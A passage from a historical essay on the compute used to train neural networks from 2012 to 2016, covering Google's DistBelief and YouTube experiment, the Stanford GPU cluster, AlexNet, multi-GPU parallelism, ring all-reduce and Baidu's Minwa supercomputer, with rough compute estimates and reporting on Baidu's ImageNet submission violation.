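Here γ is a constant shared by all weights. A weight whose gradients have been large takes smaller steps, which probably limits the damage from stale gradients. Each shard can calculate the rates for its own weights without data from the other shards.

The group also built Sandblaster, a system for methods that compute the gradient over a very large batch before each update. They used it for L-BFGS, which uses past gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss and choose better steps. A coordinator assigns small portions of the batch to replicas, and those that finish early get more. Near the end of a batch, it assigns each remaining portion to several replicas and uses the first result returned. The coordinator never handles the weights. It sends the shards instructions for vector operations, and the results stay on the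 shards. Sandblaster needs less communication than Downpour SGD because replicas fetch weights only once per batch.

On the speech task, with 1.1 billion training examples, Downpour SGD with Adagrad and 200 replicas was the fastest method tested, ahead of Sandblaster with 2,000 replicas. The cluster reached the same accuracy as a single GPU in less than a tenth of the time. But it used hundreds of times as many processors, and the comparison measured speed regardless of resources, so it shows little about efficiency. Training a network that fitted on one card was still much cheaper on a GPU.

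Dean wrote on X that Google had worked on asynchronous training for about 14 years, starting with the 2012 paper. But he told Patel that Google's researchers had been happy to use synchronous training for as long as possible because it is easier to understand. When an asynchronous run goes badly, the cause could be either the algorithm or the timing of the updates.

### The YouTube experiment

The best-known network trained with DistBelief learned from 10 million still frames, each from a different YouTube video. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) asked whether a network could learn to detect faces without labels showing which images contained one. They suspected that earlier attempts had found only simple features, such as edges, because researchers had used small networks and images to keep training times practical.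 Their own frames measured 200 × 200 pixels, while 32 × 32 was typical.

The network was an autoencoder, which learns to compress its input into a set of features and to reconstruct the input from them. It had three stages. Each one applied filters to small patches, combined the outputs of neighbouring filters (pooling) and adjusted the results for local contrast. Training each stage meant minimising this sum over all examples x:

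‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

W₁ turns the input into features and W₂ turns the features back into an input, so the first term measures the reconstruction error. The second term sums over the pooling units and is small when only a few groups of features are active, which encourages similar features to fall into the same group. Hⱼ holds the fixed weights of pooling unit j, λ sets the balance between the two terms, and ε is a small constant.

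The network had a billion weights mainly because, unlike a convolutional network, it used different filter weights at each position in the image. Five replicas of the network ran at once, each on 169 machines with 16 cores each, and the weights were divided into 256 shards. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores.

The increase in size over earlier networks depends on the comparison. Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, put most earlier networks at 1 to 10 million connections. The published abstract of the DistBelief paper by Dean and colleagues describes a network 100 times larger than any before it, but another version of the paper gives the figure as 30. A billion connections was ten times the number in Stanford's 2009 deep belief network, which had about 100 million weights.

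To look for a face detector, Le and colleagues showed the trained network 37,000 labelled test images, of which 13,026 were faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds, counted images above the threshold as faces, and recorded the accuracy. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The best neurons for cats and human bodies scored 74.8% and 76.7%.

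The group picked the best neuron and threshold using the test images themselves, which somewhat inflates these figures. But when they applied the same procedure to the untrained network, with its random weights, the best neuron for faces reached only 67.0%. When they used an existing face detector to remove training images with faces and trained again, the score fell to 72.5%. The network had evidently learned something about faces from unlabelled frames, although 81.7% is a modest score for a face detector.

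Large amounts of compute were not enough alone. Le and colleagues ran two other methods, ordinary deep autoencoders and a clustering algorithm, on the same 1,000 machines for three days, and neither got above 72.5% on faces. Small changes to the number of filters or the patch size also barely changed the score.

The group then used the learned weights as the starting point for ordinary training on labelled ImageNet photographs in about 20,000 categories, which ran on 2,000 machines for a week. The network named the right category 15.8% of the time, against a previous best of 9.3%, a relative improvement of 70%. It reached 13.6% when it started from random weights, so the YouTube stage accounted for about a third of the gain. On an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, the network scored 19.2% with unsupervised training and 16.1% without it, while the best earlier method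 scored 16.7%.

In these comparisons, the whole system worked better than earlier methods. Neither Google paper reports the ImageNet accuracy of a smaller version of the same network, so the comparisons cannot show how much of the improvement came from size.

### The Stanford GPU cluster

Few researchers outside Google had access to a thousand servers. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, set out to train networks of the same size with parts that any laboratory could buy. (COTS stands for commercial off-the-shelf, and HPC for high-performance computing.) Their cluster had 64 GPUs, with four GTX 680s in each of 16 servers. Each GPU had 4 GB of memory and could do about 1 TFLOP/s with well-optimised code. They stopped at four GPUs per server because power, cooling and the load on the CPUs become a problem somewhere between four and eight.

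The difficulty was communication. If each GPU holds a complete copy of a network with 250 million weights, the weights take up 1 GB, or 8 gigabits, and so do the gradients. Sending the gradients over ordinary Ethernet at 1 gigabit per second takes at least 8 seconds. Computing them takes only milliseconds per image, so for a batch of 96 images, the GPU would work for perhaps a few tenths of a second and then wait 8 seconds for the network. A faster GPU would spend an even larger fraction of its time waiting, because the transfer would take just as long.

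The group therefore connected the servers with 56-gigabit-per-second InfiniBand, a type of link common in supercomputers. At that rate, sending 1 GB takes about 0.14 seconds. InfiniBand also delivers small messages within microseconds, which matters when machines must exchange data several times per update.

Coates and colleagues had all the GPUs work on the same batch of images, with each handling one region. With four GPUs, for example, each would take a quarter of every 200 × 200 image and hold the weights for the neurons in that quarter. They did not use data parallelism, even with the faster links, because a copy of a billion-weight network would have filled a card's whole memory. The GPUs exchanged only the values that neurons near a border needed from the other side, never weights or their gradients. A whole batch of 96 colour images takes up only 46 MB, and the border strips are a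 fraction of that.

To manage these exchanges, the researchers wrote software in which each GPU specifies which part of a layer's output it will compute and which part of the input it needs. The software finds where these regions overlap and sends the missing values, so the rest of the program can run as if it were on a single GPU.

They also had to change the network to suit the hardware. In a locally connected network, most neurons take input from different patches, so the weights do not form one dense matrix that GPUs can multiply efficiently. The group's first program ran at only 0.3 TFLOP/s per card. They then arranged the neurons in blocks, with all neurons in a block taking input from the same patch. This turned the work into many smaller dense multiplications and raised the speed of the main computations to between 0.70 and 0.89 TFLOP/s.

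As with DistBelief, large networks gained far more from extra processors than small ones did. The cluster could train a network of more than a billion parameters in a couple of days using 3 of its 16 servers, and it trained one with 11.2 billion parameters in about three days using all 64 GPUs. The larger network had 6.5 times as many parameters as Google's largest and was trained on fewer than 2% as many machines. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) presented the cluster as a way for institutions with little money to do this kind of research.

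### How much compute the two runs used

Neither group published its training compute. The estimates that follow are new arithmetic from the hardware and training times, and they are rough. For Google's YouTube run, they assume a rated speed of 10 GFLOP/s (10¹⁰ FLOP/s) per core and the 17% utilisation that OpenAI used for CPUs:

16,000 cores × 10 GFLOP/s × 3 days × 0.17 ≈ 0.08 petaflop/s-days

For the 11.2-billion-parameter network, the estimate takes the 1 TFLOP/s that the cards could reach with good code and assumes that they never had to wait:

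64 GPUs × 1 TFLOP/s × 3 days ≈ 0.19 petaflop/s-days

The second figure is an upper limit, and counting operations gives a much lower estimate. Each weight takes part in two multiply-adds per image, one to compute the features and one to reconstruct the input. Including the backward pass, this is roughly 12 FLOP per weight per image. The group trained the second and third stages, which hold most of the weights, on two passes through 10 million images. For 11.2 billion weights, the total is about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.03 petaflop/s-days. If so, the cards averaged only about 16% of 1 TFLOP/s, because of communication, waiting and work that the count leaves out.

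Google's figure is less certain, because the papers do not identify the processors. If the cores were like those in Intel's desktop i7-960, rated at about 26 GFLOP/s each, the estimate would rise from 0.08 to 0.2 petaflop/s-days. Other evidence suggests that even 0.08 is too high. The five replicas occupied only 845 of the 1,000 machines, and each machine reserved some of its cores for reading and sending data. Dividing a network among many machines also wasted much of their time, since 81 machines gave a speedup of only 12. By operation count, one pass through the 10 million frames needed only about 0.0007 petaflop/s-days, so a total of 0.08 would imply more than a hundred passes. Le and colleagues did not report the number of passes, but Stanford obtained similar detectors with twelve GPUs in three servers. Running for two days at 1 TFLOP/s each, those GPUs could have done at most 0.024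 petaflop/s-days.

AlexNet took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days on two GPUs. The estimate for the YouTube run is near the top of OpenAI's range for 2012 to 2014, which is 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. On the same assumptions, Google's week of ImageNet training on 2,000 machines comes to about 0.38, well above that range. OpenAI describes training in this period as using one to eight GPUs, which fits most research groups, but a few could already use much larger systems.

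### Results from a larger network

The Stanford group repeated the search for face, body and cat detectors with two networks of different sizes, both trained on frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The table gives the accuracy of the best neuron in each network. Always answering "no" would score about 65%.

| Concept | Google, 1 billion parameters | Stanford, 1.8 billion | Stanford, 11.2 billion |
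|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Human bodies | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The Google and Stanford test images differed somewhat, so small gaps between the first column and the others mean little. The two Stanford columns are directly comparable, and the network with six times as many parameters did worse on all three concepts.

One comparison cannot prove that size was useless. The larger network kept nearly the same design as the smaller one, and Coates and colleagues found that extensive tuning improved its scores slightly. The test may also have put the larger network at a disadvantage, because it measures only the best single neuron. A larger network could spread its information about faces over several neurons, none of which would score very well alone.

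The training objective was a more basic problem. An autoencoder's loss falls when it reconstructs images more accurately, which does not require any neuron to respond to faces. When the group trained all the stages together in a separate test, instead of one after another, the loss fell further but the detectors did not improve. Extra compute could therefore improve a network's performance on its training task without improving its ability to recognise objects.

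Coates and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found a combination of algorithm and network design that did much better at the larger size, and that networks this large might need new methods. By 2013, Google and Stanford could both train networks with more than a billion parameters, but their unsupervised methods worked only slightly better at larger scale.

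## 2012 to 2014: AlexNet and training runs on one to eight GPUs

The Toronto group trained AlexNet on labelled photographs using two GPUs, while Google and Stanford were training much larger networks on unlabelled images. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and within two years nearly every team in the contest used GPUs.

### The AlexNet experiment

AlexNet has about 60 million weights and 650,000 neurons in eight layers, five convolutional followed by three fully connected. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million photographs in batches of 128. A network with 50 times as many weights as training images can easily overfit, meaning that it memorises its examples instead of learning to recognise new ones. To reduce overfitting, the group trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the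 neurons in a layer for each training example so that no neuron can depend too much on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of updates needed.

A GTX 580 had 3 GB of memory. During training, AlexNet took up about 2 GB on each of two cards, so the whole network would not have fitted on one. The weights needed only 240 MB, but the cards also had to store the gradients and keep every layer's outputs for all 128 images in a batch until the backward pass.

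The group therefore used model parallelism, putting half of each layer's filters or neurons on each card. They limited communication by exchanging data between the cards only at certain layers. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers took input only from outputs stored on their own card. Filters in the third layer took input from all the outputs of the second, and neurons in the three fully connected layers also took input from both cards.

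Based on the layer sizes, exchanging data only at certain layers cut the traffic for a forward pass from about 67 MB to about 16 MB per batch. The second layer produces 13 × 13 values for each of its 256 filters, so each card sends the other about 21,600 numbers per image, or 11 MB per batch. The fully connected layers account for the rest. The cards send similar amounts of gradient data during the backward pass.

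For comparison, the group trained a network on one GPU with half as many filters in most of the convolutional layers. The two-GPU network's top-1 error, the share of images for which its first choice is wrong, was 1.7 percentage points lower. Its top-5 error, the share for which the correct label is not among its five most probable, was 1.2 points lower. The comparison slightly favoured the one-GPU network because its last convolutional layer and fully connected layers were kept at full size. The two-GPU network also trained slightly faster, but the main benefit of the second GPU was room for a larger network.

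AlexNet had a top-1 error of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0% on the 2010 contest's test images. The abstract page on the conference's website still gives older figures of 39.7% and 18.9%. The group wrote that the main limits on the network's size were GPU memory and how long they were willing to train it, and they expected better results from faster GPUs and larger datasets.

### The 2012 contest and the spread of GPUs

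The Toronto team's best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. The Toronto entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. An average of five networks trained without the extra images had an error of 16.4%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the Tokyo team's. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2% on the contest's validation images, so the network itself accounts for most of the lead. OpenAI's compute estimate covers only one network, and the winning entry used more than five times as much compute.

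The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), lists the teams and their results. The GPU shares in the table come from slides by Milakov, an Nvidia engineer, in *Deep Learning With GPUs*. All error rates are for entries that used only the contest's training images.

| Year | Teams | Best top-5 error | Teams using GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | No figure |
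| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | No figure |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | 15% |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | 83% |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | 95% |

Fifteen percent of the six teams in 2012 is about one team. The 4 and 110 GPU entrants that Sze and colleagues counted for 2012 and 2014 must be submissions rather than teams, since 36 teams made 123 submissions in 2014. Nvidia had a commercial interest in these figures, but they fit the organisers' statement that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. A few teams could train such networks without a GPU. Decaf, the software behind the 2013 entry from the University of California, Berkeley, ran only on CPUs.

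GPUs alone had not changed the field. In 2011 a University of Amsterdam team had already won the contest's localisation task, which involves locating objects in images, with a support-vector machine trained on a GPU. IDSIA's networks had set records on smaller datasets, but their improvement on MNIST was four digits out of 10,000, while the Toronto team led the runner-up by about 10,900 images out of 100,000. ImageNet was also a much harder test, with full-size photographs in 1,000 categories, and computer-vision specialists had worked on it for three years. Every other team in 2012 had a higher error than the 2011 winner, so the established methods seemed to have stalled.

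Rob Fergus of New York University called the result "a big surprise", as quoted in NVIDIA's *How GPUs Help Computers Understand What They’re Seeing*.

Krizhevsky also released his code, cuda-convnet, so other groups could start from a working program. The cards it ran on had cost about $500 each when they came out. *GPU Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent to Speed Up Neural Network Training* (Paine, Jin and colleagues, 2013) extended the code to run on a supercomputer. But Fergus told an audience that his student Matthew Zeiler, whose company Clarifai won the 2013 contest, was keeping his own code private because he planned to launch a startup. AlexNet's winning margin therefore probably explains the rapid change in 2013 better than the code does, although the code made it easier for newcomers to join in.

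### Caffe and cuDNN

Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Caffe* that reproducing a published network could still take months. Their program, Caffe, developed at Berkeley, reduced this work. Users described a network layer by layer in a text file, and Caffe supplied tested code for each layer's forward and backward pass. A single setting switched between CPU and GPU. Caffe was free and came with a trained version of AlexNet, which users could adapt to a new task by training it further on their own images. Within six months of its release, several universities and companies had used it, and it had spread from computer vision to speech recognition, robotics and astronomy.

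In September 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of fast GPU routines for neural networks. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) explained in *cuDNN* that each software project had been writing its own routines and had to retune them whenever GPU designs changed. Numerical computing had long avoided this duplication with shared libraries for matrix arithmetic, but neural networks had no equivalent.

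The hardest routine to write was convolution. The "unrolling" method from 2006 was fast but needed a lot of extra memory. One layer in Nvidia's tests processed 128 images, each with 96 channels of 64 × 64 values, using 9 × 9 filters. Its input takes up about 200 MB, but unrolled it would take up 12.5 GB, more than the memory of a Tesla K40, Nvidia's high-end computing card at the time. The cuDNN routine assembles the unrolled matrix one small tile at a time in the chip's fast memory and multiplies each tile while fetching the data for the next, so it never stores the whole matrix.

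Caffe ran 36% faster with cuDNN on a K40, which cut training time by about a quarter. (The paper's table gives the times for 200 updates in seconds, but the unit must be milliseconds, because the run without cuDNN would otherwise have taken more than three days.) On five test layers, cuDNN reached 23% to 35% of the K40's rated speed. On a GTX 980, which has a newer design, it reached 30% to 51% without any changes by the user. These measurements cover only convolution, but they are close to the 33% utilisation that OpenAI assumed for GPUs.

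Better software made training much faster even on the same card. In *Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets* (2013), Yadan, Adams and colleagues at Facebook needed 10.5 days to train AlexNet for 100 epochs on one Nvidia Titan. *MatConvNet* (2014), which describes a convolutional-network toolbox for MATLAB, cited a speed of 253 images per second for Caffe with cuDNN on a Titan. At that rate, 100 epochs would take 5.5 days.

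### Runs on a single card

OpenAI's estimates for the period include several runs much smaller than those on the Google and Stanford clusters. The table also lists the hardware and training time where OpenAI used them in its estimates. The ranges for the last two runs come from OpenAI's two estimation methods.

| Run | Hardware | Time | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Not used in the estimate | Not used in the estimate | 0.000027 |
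| Dropout | 1 GTX 580 | 4 days | 0.0021 |
| Zeiler and Fergus | 1 GTX 580 | 12 days | 0.0062 |
| Sequence-to-sequence translation | 8 K20s | 10 days | 0.085 to 0.093 |
| VGG | 4 Titan Blacks | 15 days | 0.098 to 0.12 |

The dropout run comes from the Toronto group's work on that technique. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a way to show which parts of an image activate a given neuron, and used it to improve AlexNet's design. According to a later review, *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), Zeiler and Fergus used smaller filters in the first layer and restored the connections that the Toronto group had cut between the two cards. Their run took 12 card-days, close to AlexNet's 11, so the improvement came from better design with little extra compute.

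DQN, the Atari-playing program, used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet but trained on more examples, roughly 160 million against 108 million. Each example took far less compute because the input was a game screen reduced to 84 × 84 pixels and the network had only two convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer. OpenAI counted about 2.5 million multiply-adds per forward pass, compared with 724 million for AlexNet.

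### Dividing a network among four or eight GPUs

Additional cards were most useful when the network did a lot of arithmetic for each number the cards had to exchange. AlexNet did not do enough. Yadan and colleagues trained it on up to four Titans in one server, always with 256 images per update:

| Configuration | Days for 100 epochs | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 GPUs, model parallelism | 6.6 | 1.6 |
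| 2 GPUs, data parallelism | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 GPUs, data parallelism | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 GPUs, both | 4.8 | 2.2 |

With data parallelism, training on four GPUs was slightly slower than on two. At every update, each GPU had to send its gradients for all 60 million weights, and it had only 64 images to process, too few to keep its cores busy. Larger batches would have kept the cores busier, but Yadan and colleagues warned that they slow down learning.

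VGG, a network from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, suited data parallelism much better. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested the effect of depth by building networks with 11 to 19 layers of weights. They used 3 × 3 filters throughout. Two such layers in a row cover the same area as one layer of 5 × 5 filters, with fewer weights. Error fell as they added layers, and VGG came second in the 2014 classification contest with 7.3% error, behind Google's GoogLeNet.

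To train VGG, Simonyan and Zisserman modified Caffe to split each batch of 256 images equally among four GPUs and wait for all of them before updating the weights. This gave the same result as training on one GPU with the full batch, and was 3.75 times as fast. Training took two to three weeks for 370,000 updates, or about 3 to 5 seconds per update. The gradients for a 16-layer network take up about 550 MB, which the links inside a server can move in a fraction of a second. VGG does about 22 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but has only 2.3 times as many weights, so communication takes up a much smaller share of its training time than of AlexNet's.

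Software quality still mattered. *MatConvNet* reports results for a 16-layer VGG network on the same model of card, also with four in one server. The network's speed rose from 20 images per second on one card to only 45 on four, a speedup of 2.25.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, divided their English-to-French translation system by layer. The system uses two four-layer LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time and carry information forward from earlier words. The first converts the English sentence into a list of 8,000 numbers, from which the second produces the French. At every step, the second network also computes a probability for each of the 80,000 words in its French vocabulary, which requires multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000 × 80,000 matrix.

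Google's researchers put each of the four layers on its own GPU. As soon as one GPU had processed a word, it passed the result to the next and could start on the following word. The other four GPUs each handled a quarter of the French vocabulary. Splitting the work across eight GPUs raised the speed 3.7-fold, from 1,700 to 6,300 words per second. At the lower speed, the ten-day run would have taken about a month.

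Model parallelism made sense because the network had 384 million weights. With data parallelism, each GPU would have had to send about 1.5 GB of gradients per update. Model parallelism instead sends layer outputs between GPUs, and a layer's output for one word in each of 128 sentences takes up only about 0.5 MB.

OpenAI's figures for this run are probably too high. OpenAI counted 380 million multiply-adds per word, about one for each weight. But 240 million of the weights are in tables where the network looks up a list of numbers for each word, which takes almost no arithmetic. The layer sizes imply about 32 million multiply-adds to read an English word and about 112 million to produce a French one. The whole run then comes to about 0.025 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of OpenAI's figure. (The factors printed in the post multiply to 0.13, not 0.085.) If the lower count is right, the eight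 GPUs ran at about 9% of their rated speed, and the close match between OpenAI's two methods was a coincidence.

One of these translation networks alone also did not beat the older phrase-based system. It scored 30.6 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, while the older system scored 33.3. Averaging the predictions of five networks raised the score to 34.8, but training them took about five times the compute.

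### Why runs stopped at eight GPUs

Another translation project, *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014), used the same kind of eight-GPU machine and trained for 10 to 14 days. Eight GPUs were about as many as one server could hold, because the cards share its power supply, cooling and internal bus, PCI Express. A K40 can draw 235 watts, so eight can draw almost 1.9 kilowatts on top of what the CPUs use. The Stanford cluster's designers had stopped at four cards per server for this reason.

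The bus could limit training even with fewer cards. Cards under the same PCI Express switch can copy data directly to each other, while others may have to go through main memory. The test machine in *Theano-based Large-Scale Visual Recognition with Multiple GPUs* (2014) had three Titan Blacks, but the two-GPU program used only the pair under the same switch.

Krizhevsky found in 2014 that AlexNet trained up to 6.25 times as fast on eight GPUs in one server as on a single GPU, with less than a percentage point of lost accuracy, according to the survey *Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning* (2018). To get this speedup, he used data parallelism for the convolutional layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and model parallelism for the fully connected layers, which hold most of the weights.

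Adding a second server was harder. AlexNet's gradients take up 240 MB, and sending them over ordinary 1-gigabit Ethernet takes about 1.9 seconds, about as long as Yadan and colleagues' single Titan took to process a batch of 256 images. Unless the program could overlap communication with computation, a second server would not have sped up training. Faster links existed, but mainly in supercomputers and specially built clusters like Stanford's.

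Researchers also lacked shared software for larger training runs. Google did not release DistBelief. Simonyan and Zisserman had to modify Caffe themselves to train on multiple GPUs, even within one server. Chetlur and colleagues listed multi-GPU support as future work for cuDNN, and Yadan and colleagues left training across servers for later.

Paine and colleagues trained AlexNet on up to 32 of the more than 4,000 GPU nodes in Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. They used the same asynchronous method as Google's Downpour SGD, with one copy of AlexNet on each GPU. Copying data off the card after every batch would have taken too long, so in the main experiment each GPU did it only once every 600 batches.

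With eight GPUs, the network came near its best accuracy in 3.3 days, compared with 10.7 days for a full run on one, a speedup of 3.2. But its accuracy was worse, and Krizhevsky's *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (2014) called the loss of accuracy "rather significant", citing an error of 45%. Paine and colleagues had measured an error of 42.2% when they averaged predictions over ten crops of each image, as the AlexNet paper did. With 16 or 32 GPUs, the network learned much more slowly at the start, possibly because early gradients from its copies pointed in different directions and partly cancelled out.

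Such experiments remained rare. A 2016 thesis on large-scale training, *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale*, mentions no published attempt to train networks of AlexNet's size on GPUs in several servers apart from its author's own system, though it omits the work on Blue Waters. Krizhevsky's updated program, cuda-convnet2, and the public version of Google's TensorFlow that the thesis describes could use several GPUs only within a single server.

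## 2014 to 2016: training one network on tens of GPUs

Early in 2014, most large training runs used a single server with at most eight GPUs. By the end of 2016, the Chinese search company Baidu had trained a speech recogniser on 16 GPUs, and Google had trained single networks on 60 and 96. To go beyond one server, these groups needed a fast way to exchange gradients, and they had to decide whether fast machines should wait for slow ones.

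### Synchronous training and ring all-reduce

In synchronous data parallelism, N GPUs start with identical copies of the network and repeat four steps:

1. The software splits a batch into N equal parts and gives one to each GPU.
2. Each GPU runs the forward and backward passes on its own part, which gives N different gradients, g₁ to g_N.
3. The GPUs exchange their gradients and compute the average, g = (g₁ + … + g_N)/N.
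4. Each GPU changes its weights by −αg, where α is the learning rate, so the copies stay identical.

As with VGG, the result is the same as training on one GPU with the whole batch, apart from rounding, as long as the network processes each example independently.

The third step is the difficult one. The simplest method is to have one machine collect all the gradients and send back the average. AlexNet's gradients are 240 MB, so with eight GPUs the machine receives 1.9 GB and sends 1.9 GB for every update. Doubling the number of GPUs doubles that machine's traffic.

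All-reduce is an operation that adds up arrays from many processors and leaves the total on all of them. The ring version needs no central machine, because each GPU sends data only to the next one in the ring. With N GPUs, each divides its gradient into N chunks. In the first phase, every GPU repeatedly passes a chunk to its neighbour and adds the chunk it receives to its own corresponding chunk. After N − 1 steps, each GPU holds the finished sum for one chunk. In the second phase, the GPUs pass the finished chunks round the ring for another N − 1 steps, until every GPU has all of them.

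Each step moves 1/N of the gradient, so the total time is about:

2(N − 1)/N × gradient size ÷ link speed

For AlexNet on eight GPUs, with links that carry 6 GB per second, this comes to:

2 × 7/8 × 240 MB ÷ 6 GB/s = 0.07 seconds

With 64 GPUs the exchange would take 0.08 seconds, because the factor 2(N − 1)/N never exceeds 2. But over 1-gigabit Ethernet, the exchange among eight GPUs would take 3.4 seconds.

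Even 0.07 seconds of communication is almost as long as the computation. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016), a paper on Google's machine-learning software of that name, lists 0.081 seconds for one AlexNet training step on a Titan X, a GPU from 2015. If eight such GPUs computed first and communicated afterwards, they would train only about 4.3 times as fast as one. Programs can avoid much of this delay by sending the gradients of the last layers while the backward pass is still working through the earlier layers. This helps AlexNet in particular, since its last three layers hold most of the weights.

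Ring all-reduce came from supercomputing. According to the survey *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020), Patarasuk and a colleague proved in 2009 that no all-reduce method needs less bandwidth than the ring method, and Baidu was the first to use it in deep learning. When Baidu released a ring all-reduce library, insideHPC's *Baidu Releases Fast Allreduce Library for Deep Learning* (2017) still described the technique as underused in the field, and reported a 31-fold speedup on 40 GPUs.

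The formula leaves out the fixed delay at the start of each transfer. These delays add up because a ring of 64 GPUs needs 126 steps, each moving less than 4 MB. *A Quantitative Survey of Communication Optimizations in Distributed Deep Learning* (2020) notes that Nvidia's communication library later added a tree-shaped method, whose delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of GPUs. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Life of a Token* that communication can still be the main bottleneck when companies train language models on thousands of chips.

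### Different methods for different layers

Krizhevsky's eight-GPU program, which he described in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, had less data to exchange because it used data parallelism only for the convolutional layers. In networks like AlexNet, these layers account for 90% to 95% of the arithmetic but only about 5% of the weights, so their gradients total about 12 MB. The program divided the fully connected layers among the GPUs, so it never had to send their gradients.

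Each GPU runs the convolutional layers on its own 128 images, but its part of the fully connected layers needs the outputs for all the GPUs' images, so the GPUs have to share their results. In Krizhevsky's experiments, one GPU sent its outputs to all the others, and while they processed those 128 images, the next GPU sent its own. With eight GPUs, seven-eighths of the communication overlapped with computation.

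The turns also made it possible to update the fully connected layers after every 128 images and the convolutional layers only after the full batch. The table covers training on up to eight K20 GPUs in one server and gives the error rates for both ways of updating.

| GPUs | Full batch | Hours | Speedup | Error, full batch everywhere | Error, 128 in fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
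| 1 | 128 | 98.1 | 1.0 | 42.33% | Same run |
| 2 | 256 | 50.2 | 1.95 | 42.63% | 42.27% |
| 4 | 512 | 26.2 | 3.74 | 42.59% | 42.44% |
| 8 | 1,024 | 15.7 | 6.25 | 43.28% | 42.86% |

The hours and speedups are for the method that uses the full batch everywhere; the other method took up to 2% longer. A few months earlier, Yadan and colleagues had reached a speedup of only 2.2 on four GPUs, using the same kind of parallelism in every layer.

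Going from four GPUs to eight helped less, partly because only four cards at a time could communicate at full speed. The fully connected layers were also too small to divide well. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, each GPU needed 2.1 microseconds per image to compute its share and 2.7 to receive the data. Krizhevsky expected that using more than eight GPUs would require networks with fewer connections in these layers.

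### Baidu's Minwa supercomputer

Baidu went well past eight GPUs with Minwa, a supercomputer for training neural networks. According to *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015), Minwa had 36 servers with four K40m GPUs each, connected by the same 56-gigabit InfiniBand that the Stanford group had used in 2013. The 144 GPUs had a combined rated speed of about 0.6 petaflops. At 33% utilisation, Minwa could do 0.2 petaflop/s-days of computation in a day, roughly 35 times the total used to train AlexNet.

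Minwa's software used Krizhevsky's hybrid method for networks too large for one card, and plain data parallelism for the rest. With data parallelism, each GPU collected one part of the gradient from all the others, added it up and sent back the sum. Each GPU sent and received as much data as in a ring, but exchanged it directly with all the others. Transfers ran in the background until the next forward pass needed the new weights. With 64 GPUs, the machine processed images 47 times as fast as with one. In a separate test, 32 GPUs reached 80% accuracy 24.7 times as fast as one. The time to reach a given accuracy is the better measure, because a run can process images quickly and still learn slowly.

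The Baidu team used this speed to train on many more variations of each photograph, with shifted colours, darkened edges and distorted shapes. They also trained on images of 512 × 512 pixels instead of the usual 256 × 256. Their main network resembled VGG but had 212.7 million weights. They called their approach "brute force" and accepted that a more careful design might reach the same results with less computation, but wrote that "human effort is precisely what we want to avoid".

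In May 2015 Baidu's team reported a top-5 error of 4.58% on ImageNet for a combination of six networks, ahead of Google's 4.82% and Microsoft's 4.94%. The contest's organisers soon found that the team had broken the rules. The test server allowed two submissions a week, to prevent teams from tuning their systems to the test images. ImageNet (2015) reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, including more than 40 in five days in March. The organisers said the results were not directly comparable with those of other groups and asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months.

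Baidu dismissed the team leader, Ren Wu, after an internal inquiry, but he denied cheating. In AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), he argued that the limit applied to each person, so a team of five could have made about 260 submissions. Even under that reading, the team was limited to ten submissions a week, and Wu conceded that they had exceeded this twice.

The extra submissions could explain much of Baidu's lead. An error rate measured on 100,000 images varies by about 0.07 percentage points by chance. If a team submits 200 equally good and independent entries and reports the best, that entry's error will on average be about 0.18 points too low. Baidu led Google by 0.24 points. The effect would be smaller if Baidu's entries were similar to one another, as they probably were, and larger if the team used the test results to choose its methods. The extra submissions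 do not affect the speedups on Minwa, which do not depend on the test server.

### Deep Speech 2

Another Baidu group, in Silicon Valley, built the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2. The group included Andrew Ng and Adam Coates, who had worked on the Stanford cluster, and Dario Amodei, who later co-wrote *AI and compute*. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) reports that training one model took 3 to 6 weeks on a single GPU. On 8 or 16 Titan X GPUs it took 3 to 5 days, so the researchers could test ideas much more often.

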